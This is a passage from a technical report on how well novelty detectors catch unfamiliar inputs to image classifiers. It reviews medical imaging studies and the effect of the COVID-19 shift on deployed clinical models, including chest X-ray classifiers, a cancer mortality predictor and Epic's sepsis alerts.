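| A different kind of image | 25.8% | 2.5% |
| An unseen class of the same kind | 64.4% | 64.3% |

The filter would stop a holiday photograph sent to the X-ray service by mistake, but it would let a chest X-ray of an unknown disease through to the classifier, because the image is still a chest X-ray.

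### Training on outliers and adding a class

Outlier exposure is the usual name for training on outliers, one of the cures for overconfidence described earlier. It minimises

loss = average ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar images + α × average ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

where ℓ measures how far the prediction f is from its target, y is the correct label, and u gives every category the same probability. The factor α determines how much the outliers count. With three categories, the target for an outlier is 33.3% each, so a network that has learned this well sends similar images to review.

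The benefit of training on example outliers depends on how well it generalizes to other kinds of outliers. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, training on noise did not improve detection of unfamiliar photographs that resembled the familiar ones. When Li and colleagues used varied photographs as the outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved for most collections of unseen classes, but not for handwritten digits, which looked little like the outliers.

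The network's accuracy also fell by more than 10% on distorted images of categories it knew and on images of those categories from other collections. A hospital with a new scanner usually wants the model to keep working on the new images, and outlier exposure can make that harder.

Researchers often test such methods by fitting a detector to some images from an outlier collection and checking it on others from the same collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) argues that this inflates the apparent gain, because a detector can learn to recognise the collection itself. Its own tests use images from a collection left out of the fitting entirely.

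An extra "none of these" class depends on examples in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Li and colleagues consider the extra class the most natural way to correct the mismatch, but only where developers can collect examples that represent the inputs the system will receive.

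### Larger models and more data

Networks trained on more kinds of images learn more features, including some that can separate dogs from cats even when training didn't require that distinction. Li and colleagues agree that this helps, but found that the hardest cases improved slowly. The largest of the 12 networks they compared was a DINOv2 model pretrained on images from the internet. Even with this network, the linear classifier with access to novel examples had an AUROC more than 5 percentage points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the lowest miss rate was 80.2% for a network with 26 million parameters and 64.4% for one with 6.7 billion.

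More training data can weaken detectors that rely on a Bayesian network's uncertainty about its weights. That uncertainty shrinks as the network sees more familiar examples, while the number of things outside the training data stays the same. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that its ability to detect novel images fell towards that of an ordinary layer as they added data.

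Vision-language models, which match pictures to written descriptions, offer another way to use what a large model knows. An operator can give the model names for things outside the classifier's categories and compute

familiarity = match with known names / (match with known names + match with other names)

If a picture matches "Denison barb" far better than "electric ray", its familiarity is low. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this on their 655 images, with these results for the best model, SigLIP2-g:

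| Other names supplied | Missed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary database | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known categories, from a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the novel objects | 6.0% |

The model's features could evidently distinguish most of these objects, even though ordinary detectors did poorly. Detection was limited by the list of names. The 6.0% is a best case rather than the result of a working detector, because an operator doesn't know the right names beforehand. A hospital could list rare diseases that its classifier has no label for, but it couldn't list a disease that nobody has described.

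### Generative models

Density models and other generative models avoid the classifier's narrow view by learning what the images themselves look like. Li and colleagues object that these models also estimate the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel depends on the ratio

p(x | novel) / p(x)

and a model of familiar images supplies only the bottom half.

They illustrate this with a single measurement that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar cases and on 2 for novel cases, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar cases flags values far from 0 in either direction, even though very negative values are almost certainly familiar, and has an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left, for example at −1,000, describes the familiar cases very poorly but has an AUROC of 0.921, because it gives lower likelihoods to larger values.

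The same thing happened with real features. Making a statistical model of ImageNet features less accurate steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, did badly at detecting photographs of textures as novel. It could often rebuild these photographs accurately without having trained on them. It did reasonably well on plants and animals from iNaturalist.

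*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) avoids using the likelihood directly. Its model converts each image into a list of numbers that should look like random noise if the image is familiar, and a statistical test checks whether they do. Li and colleagues had warned that the result of such a test depends on which property it measures. For example, a list of all zeros would pass a test of the average but fail a test of the variation, because it has the right average for random noise but far too little variation.

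### How many flags are novel

Even a detector that misses few novel cases can produce mostly false alarms when such cases are rare. Suppose 100 of the X-ray service's 10,000 daily cases show an unseen disease. The detector correctly leaves 95% of familiar cases unflagged and misses 60% of novel ones, which is roughly the average miss rate for output scores in Li and colleagues' tests. It would then flag 495 familiar cases and 40 novel ones each day.

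| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 flagged cases, or 7.5%, are novel. Even if the detector caught all 100 patients with the new disease, the share would rise only to 100 in 595, or 17%, because it would still flag 495 familiar cases. If the disease were ten times rarer, about four of some 500 flagged cases would be novel. If it made up a tenth of all cases, as it might in an epidemic, 400 of 850 flagged cases would be novel, but the detector would miss another 600 patients with the disease.

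The flags are still better than a random sample for finding errors. All 40 novel cases are errors, and if the model is wrong on 2% of the flagged familiar cases, as it is on familiar cases in general, those add about 10 more errors. That is one error per 11 reviews, compared with one in 34 for a random sample and one in seven for the service's existing low-confidence queue. But the 535 reviews would use more than half of the radiologists' 1,000 daily reviews, and some of the 40 novel cases would have had low confidence and gone to a radiologist anyway.

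## How novelty detectors perform on medical images

Novelty detectors can find medical images that a confident classifier gets wrong, but mainly when the image looks different from the training images, for example because it came from a different scanner or has a ruler in the frame. They are much less reliable when an ordinary-looking image shows a disease that was absent from training. Most studies also measure only whether a detector recognises novelty, not whether the predictions it flags are wrong.

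### Tissue, surgery and brain scans

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 detectors on three medical classifiers. One classifier sorts small crops of tumour tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. Another names the instrument in video frames of gallbladder surgery, and a third distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on MRI scans. The hardest tests used related but novel images, including tissue from other tumours (some of them in dogs), instruments from other operations, and brain scans that showed strokes or tumours or came from a CT scanner.

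The table gives AUROC on these images for seven of the detectors. The last column is the average miss rate at 95%.

| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 | 12.0% |
| ViM (features and output) | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 | 48.8% |
| Residual (features) | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.967 | 0.798 | 49.9% |
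| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 | 51.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 | 62.6% |
| Softmax probability | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 | 91.7% |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 | 92.3% |

The softmax probability did little better than guessing, which would miss 95% of the novel images. The supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* reports that feature-based detectors did better on average than output-based ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 versus 0.56 on tissue, 0.71 versus 0.49 on surgery, and 0.92 versus 0.52 on brain scans.

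Gutbrod and colleagues acknowledge that the top score of 0.961 may be misleading. The detector that achieved it combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network. It learned how to weight them from examples of both familiar and novel images, but a hospital has no examples of a disease that nobody has seen yet. The early layers also respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which change with the scanner. The detector was almost perfect at flagging dog tissue from another scanner and institution, but much worse at flagging a different tumour type from the same species, scanner and institution as the training data.

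Output scores failed on the surgical images because the classifier was more confident on some novel instruments than on familiar ones. Its average confidence when it chose the label "grasper" was 79% for familiar images and 94% for images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. Output-based detectors had an average AUROC of 0.34 on these images, so raising the confidence threshold would tend to send familiar cases to review before the novel ones.

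The benchmark does not measure how many of the novel images the classifiers got wrong. A dividing cell in a dog tumour counts as novel, but "dividing cell" is still the right label. The top detector perfectly separated familiar brain scans from scans made on a withheld MRI machine or with a different type of MRI sequence. A hospital that used it would send every scan from a new machine to review, including those the classifier labels correctly.

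### Chest X-rays

Feature-based detectors don't always perform best on medical images. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on everyday photographs and chest X-rays in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For the photographs, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to recognise house numbers as novel. For the X-rays, they trained one classifier to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung and tested it on X-rays of patients with fractures. They trained another to tell lung opacity from fluid around the lungs and tested it on X-rays of patients with fractures or pneumonia. None of these novel patients had either condition that the classifier was trained to identify, so every prediction for them was wrong.

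| Detector (AUROC) | House numbers | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Ensemble | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |

The Mahalanobis detector was the best single-network method on photographs and the worst of these four on X-rays with fractures. When Berger and colleagues plotted the network's features, the house numbers were separate from the familiar photographs, but the fractures overlapped heavily with the two known conditions. Reducing the number of features did not help.

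ODIN was the only detector that worked well on all three tests. It changes each pixel slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, on the assumption that confidence will rise more for familiar images than for novel ones. It then applies a high softmax temperature. Nearly all the benefit came from changing the pixels. Temperature had no effect on ODIN's AUROC on X-rays, but it affected whether an operator could set a workable threshold. At a temperature of 1, the network was very confident about almost every altered X-ray, and at 1,000, the setting used for photographs, it was underconfident. A temperature of 5 restored good calibration.

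ODIN was less successful on the images in *OpenMIBOOD*, where it ranked 15th of 24 detectors with an average AUROC of 0.542. The two studies used different networks and kinds of novelty, so a hospital can't predict from either result how well ODIN would do on its own images.

A much easier test can make a detector look ready for use. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, added a novelty check to a chest X-ray system and tested it on X-rays of other parts of the body. The check flagged those images, but this doesn't show whether it would notice an unknown lung disease.

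### Rulers and annotations

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) measured novelty detection and error detection on the same images. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations. The novel images were 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. These had the same possible diagnoses as the training images, so the networks could still classify them correctly.

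The table gives results for one of the two network designs, averaged over five training runs. "Novelty" is the AUROC for distinguishing images with the added objects from those without. "Errors" is the error-detection AUC.

| Detector | Skin, novelty | Skin, errors | Breast, novelty | Breast, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Ensemble | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
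| DICE (output-based, tuned on novel images) | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.580 | 0.709 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.539 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better than softmax at finding the rulers and annotations, but worse at finding wrong diagnoses. On breast ultrasound, it was barely better than chance at finding errors. The ordering was the same with the second network design, where error-detection AUCs were 0.620 for softmax and 0.578 for Mahalanobis on skin, and 0.624 and 0.522 on ultrasound. DICE had the best error-detection results in the table but ranked last of 24 methods for novelty detection in *OpenMIBOOD*.

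Anthony and Kamnitsas covered the added objects with nearby patches of the same image and ran the network again to see how the objects had affected each diagnosis. In some cases, the ruler had made the network confident in a wrong diagnosis. In others, the network's diagnosis was right only when the ruler was visible, perhaps because the ruler resembled a pattern that the network had learned to associate with that diagnosis.

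A confidence threshold improved accuracy but removed few of the images with rulers or annotations. It also increased the share of accepted novel images that were diagnosed correctly only because of the added object. The error-detection AUC counts those predictions as successes, although they could become errors at a clinic that uses rulers differently. A Mahalanobis threshold removed more of the novel images, but distance from the training data was a poor guide to whether the diagnosis was wrong, and the remaining predictions could be less accurate than with no threshold.

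### The unknown category in the 2019 skin challenge

Skin diagnosis is a good test of how detectors handle unseen classes because there are hundreds of skin conditions and many are too rare to train on. In 2019, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a public challenge with 25,331 training images of eight kinds of skin lesion, taken through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope. The test set had 8,238 images, of which 2,047 (about a quarter) showed something else, such as a scar, eczema, psoriasis or an infection. Entrants knew that the test would include an unknown category, but the organisers gave them no examples of it.

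Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, analysed the results. Sixty-four teams had submitted 129 algorithms that used only the images. The best 25 algorithms assigned an average of 11% of the unknown images to the unknown category, the same as picking one of nine labels at random. They labelled 47.1% as cancer:

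| Label given to unknown images | Share |
|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 32.4% |
| Melanoma | 7.8% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 6.9% |
| One of the five other known conditions | about 42% |
| Unknown (correct) | 11% |

The algorithms tended to confuse conditions that look alike. They labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, probably because both are pink, and 31% of normal variations in skin colour as melanoma. Acting on these cancer labels would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. The algorithms also labelled about a third of infections as moles or benign keratoses, which are harmless growths, so those infections could go untreated.

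These figures are based on labels alone, so they do not show how many of the errors a 90% confidence threshold would have sent to a doctor. Review would not have corrected all of them. In a separate test, 18 dermatologists sorted images into the same nine categories and recognised 26% of the unknown ones, compared with 6% for the algorithms. The dermatologists saw only still images, and a doctor who can examine the patient or take a biopsy should do better. But a hospital that sends unfamiliar images to a remote reader cannot assume the reader will recognise them.

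*Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the winning team collected 353 images from the web, including healthy skin, warts and cysts, to train a ninth class for unknown images. The model almost never predicted this class. Combalia and colleagues report that the top algorithm identified 1.6% of the unknown images, or about 33 of 2,047. Gessert and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.3%, calculated differently.

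Yet the score for the ninth class usually ranked unknown images above known ones (AUC 0.775), even though it was rarely the highest of the nine scores. A separate, lower threshold on that score would have flagged more of the unknown images but also caused more false alarms.

Adding the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location reduced the AUC to 0.612. The web images had no patient information, and the model seems to have learned that missing information meant "unknown". The team had tried to prevent this by randomly deleting patient information during training.

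### Evaluations that leave the unknown category out

In *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (November 2026), Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik tested a new model on the official ISIC 2019 test set. They excluded all 2,047 images labelled unknown because the model has only eight labels. On the remaining 6,191 images, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for each category) was 65%.

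The 2019 winner's 63.6% was an average over nine categories, including the unknown category, on which it scored only 1.6%. If all nine had equal weight, its average over the eight known categories was about (9 × 63.6% − 1.6%) / 8 = 71%, which is higher than the 65% that Alptekin and colleagues reported for those eight. If they had counted the unknown category and their model had got every image in it wrong, their average would have fallen to 58%.

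The exclusion also removes the most useful test of the model's confidence. Alptekin and colleagues applied temperature scaling twice to make the probabilities more reliable, but they checked the result only on conditions that are among the model's classes. Their evaluation cannot show whether the model would classify a scar as a carcinoma with 40% or 99% confidence.

In *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, Ma, Han and Liu (2026) keep an "unknown" category but assign an image to it only if no known condition reaches 60% confidence. This is the same test as confidence-based routing, so it misses every unknown lesion on which the model is confident. Their comparison on the official test set includes the unknown images, but they tested their later improvements only on the eight known conditions.

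### Detecting unseen skin conditions with examples of rare ones

Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) had more success by training on real examples of rare conditions. Their paper, *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used ordinary photographs from 17 clinical sites in California and Hawaii. The classifier had to recognise 26 common conditions. The researchers divided another 199 conditions, each with fewer than 100 cases, among the training, validation and test sets so that none appeared in more than one set. The test set contained 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 cases of 65 rare conditions absent from the training set.

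Hierarchical outlier detection gives each of the 68 rare training conditions its own label instead of one shared "none of these" label. The novelty score is the sum of the probabilities for all 68. Suppose the network gives an unseen rash a probability of 1% for each rare condition and 32% for the common conditions together. The novelty score is then 68%, so the detector can flag the case even though no single rare condition looks likely. During training, a second penalty applies when the network confuses common conditions as a group with rare ones.

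| Method | AUROC for unseen conditions | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One extra class | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 extra classes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 extra classes and second penalty | 0.794 | 74.0% |

The examples improved detection without reducing accuracy on common conditions, but only when the second penalty had a small weight. Increasing that weight tenfold cut accuracy to 50.5% and the AUROC to 0.713.

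Even with the best version, a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, common or unseen, misclassified 65.9% of the other. Roy and colleagues point out that the test may have been harder than practice in one respect, because some rare conditions in a real clinic would be among those used in training. The 26-condition classifier also got every unseen condition wrong, but the AUROC does not show how many of those errors had high confidence.

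### Retinal scans with a few examples

Hospitals cannot always collect a thousand cases of a rare disease. In *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023) tested how much a handful of cases would help. Their network classified cross-sectional scans of the retina as healthy or as showing one of three forms of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The novel scans showed diabetic macular oedema, retinal vein occlusion or Stargardt disease. As an easier test, they also used ordinary photographs of the retina, which look nothing like the scans.

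One of the scores, cosine distance, compares the direction of an image's features with the average direction for each known category and ignores the size of the features. In the table, the networks with examples saw four scans of each new disease during training.

| Network and score (AUROC) | New diseases | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, softmax probability | 0.691 | 0.613 |
| No examples, Mahalanobis | 0.656 | 0.894 |
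| No examples, cosine distance | 0.851 | 0.994 |
| With examples, probability of extra class | 0.935 | 0.671 |
| With examples, cosine distance | 0.911 | 0.992 |

With only twelve examples, the extra class recognised most new scans of the same diseases. But its probability did not reliably detect the retinal photographs, which should have been easier to catch. Cosine distance worked for both the scans and the photographs. With eight examples per disease, it scored 0.937 on the new diseases, and classification of macular degeneration did not get worse.

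The training examples came from the same three diseases as the test scans, so the scores of 0.935 and 0.937 do not apply to a disease with no collected examples. Google's test used different conditions for training and testing, and reached only 0.794 with 1,111 training cases of rare conditions. It also used a different kind of image, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the overlap in diseases matters. The 0.851 that cosine distance scored without any examples is the better guide to how the retinal detector might handle an unexpected disease.

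The results for Mahalanobis distance suggest why a detector that works in one medical study can fail in another. Mahalanobis distance clearly beat softmax at finding rulers and annotations. When the images were of the usual kind but showed new diseases, it did worse than softmax on skin conditions, retinal diseases and fractures. It did better than softmax on the mixture of fractures and pneumonia, but its AUROC was only 0.526.

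### Errors caught per case reviewed

To decide how to allocate its reviews, a hospital needs to know how many errors it would catch per case reviewed if it chose cases by confidence, by a novelty score or by both. None of these studies measured all three methods with the same number of reviews.

The Oxford comparison comes closest. Softmax confidence had a higher error-detection AUC than Mahalanobis distance for both kinds of image and both networks. A hospital with similar images that could use only one of the two scores should therefore choose confidence. But the AUC covers every threshold, so it does not give the number of errors in, say, the first 10% of cases sent to review.

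Anthony and Kamnitsas also combined the two scores, removing predictions that failed a Mahalanobis threshold and then those that failed a softmax threshold. The remaining predictions were more accurate, and fewer were influenced by rulers or annotations. But the combination rejected more cases than either threshold alone, and a stricter confidence threshold that also rejected more cases might have raised accuracy as much. A fair test would compare the methods at the same number of rejected cases. The study was also small, with about 55 ultrasound images in the familiar test set.

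If the X-ray service from the earlier examples raised its 90% confidence threshold slightly, reviewers would catch about one extra error for every ten extra reviews, assuming confidence is well calibrated. Adding a novelty detector to flag accepted cases would be a better use of reviews only if more than one in ten of the flagged cases were errors.

Suppose 90 of the 9,000 accepted cases show an unseen disease, and the detector performs like ViM in *OpenMIBOOD*, flagging 51% of novel cases and 5% of familiar ones. It would flag 46 novel cases and 446 familiar ones. If the familiar cases have the usual error rate of 0.67%, about three of those 446 are also wrong. That makes 49 errors in 492 reviews, or one in ten, the same rate as extending the confidence queue. With only nine novel cases, the hospital would need about 60 reviews to find each error, and with 450 it would need about three.

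This calculation assumes that the detector finds novel cases as often among confident predictions as among all predictions. None of these studies tested this. If the detector mostly flags novel cases on which the classifier already has low confidence, the extra reviews would catch fewer errors than calculated.

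## The COVID-19 pandemic as an abrupt shift for deployed models

In early 2020, COVID-19 changed hospitals' patients and care practices within weeks, causing several kinds of distribution shift at once. The disease was new to every diagnostic model. Hospitals postponed routine operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. Many people also stayed away from clinics, so their records contained fewer test results. Researchers could compare models' results before and after this unplanned change because models trained on older data stayed in use.

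To show that a model made a confident error, a study needs the model's score for the case, the threshold and the right answer. Two studies of chest X-rays and one of cancer patients come close to having all three. Most other studies from the period report a change in overall accuracy or in the number of alerts, which could come from errors at any level of confidence.

### Infected patients whose X-rays scored as normal

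A model that sorts X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal" has an advantage over the X-ray service's three-label model, because "abnormal" is a correct answer even for a new disease. Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021) tested such a system at Google in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*. They trained it on about 250,000 X-rays taken in five Indian cities between 2010 and 2018. These images predated COVID-19, and the researchers had removed all known tuberculosis cases.

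One proposed use was for radiologists to read only the images that the system scored as abnormal and leave the rest for later. The researchers chose a cautious threshold, meant to catch 95% of cases. An image that scores below this threshold is an accepted case, at least until someone reads it.

The table shows the results at this setting. In the first row, "affected" means that a majority of three radiologists judged the case abnormal, and in the other rows it means having the disease.

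| Test images | Scored as normal | Affected, among these | Affected, among all images | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, India | 2,313 of 7,747 | 2% | 24% | 0.87 |
| Tuberculosis, China | 199 of 462 | 12% | 52% | 0.95 |
| Tuberculosis, United States | 51 of 133 | 2% | 40% | 0.97 |
| COVID-19, first Illinois hospital | 109 of 1,819 | 15% | 32% | 0.68 |
| COVID-19, second Illinois hospital | 59 of 605 | 44% | 48% | 0.65 |

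At the second Illinois hospital, about 26 (44%) of the 59 images that the system scored as normal came from infected patients. A random choice of 59 images would have included about 28. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 57%, but a "normal" score there was hardly any evidence that a patient was free of COVID-19.

The threshold kept the number of missed patients low only because the system labeled 90% of the images abnormal. When the researchers tested a stricter threshold, meant to avoid false alarms, the system scored 537 of the 605 images as normal, including those of about 240 of the 290 infected patients.

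The system read some of the 26 images correctly. The researchers defined infection by a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, and some infected patients have clear lungs on an X-ray. For those patients, "normal" describes the X-ray accurately but misses the infection. When Nabulsi and colleagues measured how well the system recognised visible abnormalities of any cause in the same two hospitals, the AUC was 0.86.

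Radiologists had similar trouble. Each image from the second hospital went to one of four American radiologists, who saw no other information about the patient. Of the 352 images they called normal, 38% came from infected patients, compared with 44% of those the system called normal. At the first hospital, the shares were 22% for the radiologists and 15% for the system. Sending the 59 images to a radiologist would therefore have corrected only some of the errors, unless the radiologist also had a test result or the patient's symptoms.

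The network had never trained on COVID-19 or tuberculosis, but Nabulsi and colleagues had adjusted its threshold for each disease. They set the COVID-19 threshold using 200 images with known test results from the first Illinois hospital, and they set the tuberculosis threshold in the same way. In the first weeks of the pandemic, a hospital would have had to use its old threshold until it had images from enough tested patients to choose a new one.

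Tuberculosis was also absent from the training labels, apart from any cases that the original reports failed to mention, yet the system handled it well. On both tuberculosis collections, its "normal" calls were more reliable than the radiologists'. So novelty alone does not explain the poor COVID-19 results. The comparison groups differed too. Everyone in the COVID-19 collections had been ill enough, or exposed enough, for a doctor to order a test, and between a quarter and a third of the uninfected patients had some other abnormality on their X-rays. The system correctly called many of those images abnormal, but these calls counted as errors when it was scored on detecting COVID-19.

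### Other lung conditions labelled as COVID-19

Models built during the pandemic could make the opposite mistake. Kusakunniran, Karnjanapreechakorn and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 detection and heatmap generation in chest x-ray images*, trained a network in Bangkok on 100 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 100 entirely clear ones. They tested it on new images of both kinds and on 200 images of kinds absent from its training data: 100 from patients with other illnesses, including tuberculosis, pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, and 100 from elderly people without lung disease who had slight scarring or wear in the spine.

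| Test images | Labelled COVID-19 | Labelled COVID-19 with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (42 images) | 97% | 83% |
| Entirely clear (5,118 images) | 2% | 0% |
| Other findings (200 images) | 85% | 56% |

This is the most direct evidence of confident errors from the pandemic. The network mislabeled 170 of the 200 unfamiliar images, with at least 90% confidence in 112 of those errors. If a hospital had used the X-ray service's threshold, doctors would have reviewed the other 58 errors and the system would have acted on the 112. On clear X-rays, the same threshold removed nearly every false alarm. Anyone who tested it only on the two kinds of image used in training would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly.

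The network could have chosen the correct label, "not COVID-19", for all 200 images. But it had seen that label only on images of spotless lungs, so it may have treated any mark on an image as evidence of the disease. This resembles the shortcut features described earlier. Only 100 of the images came from sick patients, so at least 12 of the 112 errors involved people whose lungs a doctor would have called essentially normal.

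When Kusakunniran and colleagues included 60 of the unfamiliar images in the training data, the share of the remaining ones labelled COVID-19 fell from 85% to 7%, but the share of COVID-19 cases that the network detected also fell, from 97% to 73%. Giving the other findings their own label worked better. That version detected 80% of COVID-19 cases and mislabelled 3% of the images with other findings. The test set contained 42 COVID-19 images, so the difference between 73% and 80% amounts to about three patients.

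### Missed deaths among cancer patients

Neither X-ray system was making decisions about patients when researchers tested it, but a model at the University of Pennsylvania was in daily use. It estimates the chance that a cancer patient will die within 180 days, using records from the previous six months. If the estimate is 10% or more, the doctor gets a prompt to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) followed the model through 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020.

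A predicted risk below 10% is equivalent to a confidence above 90% that the patient will survive. When such a patient died within the 180 days, the model had made a confident error and the doctor had received no prompt. Among patients who died, the share who had scored below the threshold rose from 41.0% before the pandemic to 57.5% between June and December 2020. These figures use each patient's first appointment in the period. With a randomly chosen appointment, the share rose from about 29% to 40%.

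Overall mortality was similar in both periods, as were the patients' ages, other illnesses and laboratory values. The main changes were in how patients used the clinics:

| | Before the pandemic | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments by phone or video | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Appointments with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Appointments above the 10% threshold | 34.7% | 28.2% |

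In the later period, the average predicted risk was 14.0% for patients with recent laboratory tests and 1.5% for those without. Before 2020, a patient with no recent tests was probably doing well. During the pandemic, some seriously ill patients also had no recent tests because they were avoiding the clinic, and the model gave them the same low scores. The winning skin-lesion model in the 2019 challenge also seems to have used missing information to make its predictions.

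By a rough estimate, the missing tests account for 0.8 of the 2.2 percentage points by which the average score fell, from 13.2% before the pandemic to 11.0% in late 2020. If 17.7% of patients had still lacked tests in late 2020, and the groups with and without tests had each kept their average score, the overall average would have been 0.177 × 1.5% + 0.823 × 14.0% = 11.8%, which is 0.8 points above the actual figure. Parikh and colleagues caution that differences they could not measure, such as how advanced the cancers were, may also have contributed. The study covers a single institution.

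The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that the model flagged substantially fewer high-risk patients, but its calibration and overall ability to rank patients did not decline markedly. These findings are compatible because some low-risk patients die even when the model is well calibrated, so when more patients fall below the threshold, more of the deaths occur there. A hospital that monitored only calibration could have missed the change.

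The hospital also could not know that a low score was wrong until the patient died, up to six months later, and even then somebody had to compare the death with the old score. Without a prompt, these patients still had appointments with a doctor, but they may have missed an early conversation about their care.

### Sepsis alerts and the nurses who received them

An excess of alerts is much easier to notice. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the records company Epic Systems that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, including at most one per patient per day.

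| Week, relative to first case | Patients | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before and the third week after, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so healthier patients had gone and more of the remaining patients, as a share, were seriously ill. This can explain part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert, but not the rise in total alerts. If all 953 original alerts had come from the kind of patient who remained, the share of patients with an alert would have reached 14%. The additional alerts must have come from patients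 who were sicker than before or who had symptoms that the model associated with sepsis.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had said there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and attribute them to the change in patients. COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a fever was a sign of bacterial infection less often than in the training data. One of the letter's writers chaired the committee that switched the model off, so the letter is a first-hand account of the decision.

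Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were right, however, and they point out that even accurate alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward. More than a quarter of the patients admitted in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the alerts may have been for patients in real danger. The study shows that the model's output changed suddenly and the burden on staff grew, but not that confident errors became more common.

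The pause also depended on which errors the nurses could see. They could check each alert against the patient's condition, but they received no alert when a patient with sepsis had a low score. Such cases were common with this model, according to earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which found that it detected 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients at standard thresholds. About 12% of its alerts were correct. If the pandemic had instead halved the number of alerts, probably no one would have complained.

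Epic released a revised model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found it better than the original at all four health systems. At thresholds set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, the model missed the other 40%, and between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the health systems, so a threshold copied from one system to another could be badly wrong. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

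### A risk score that always flags one patient in ten

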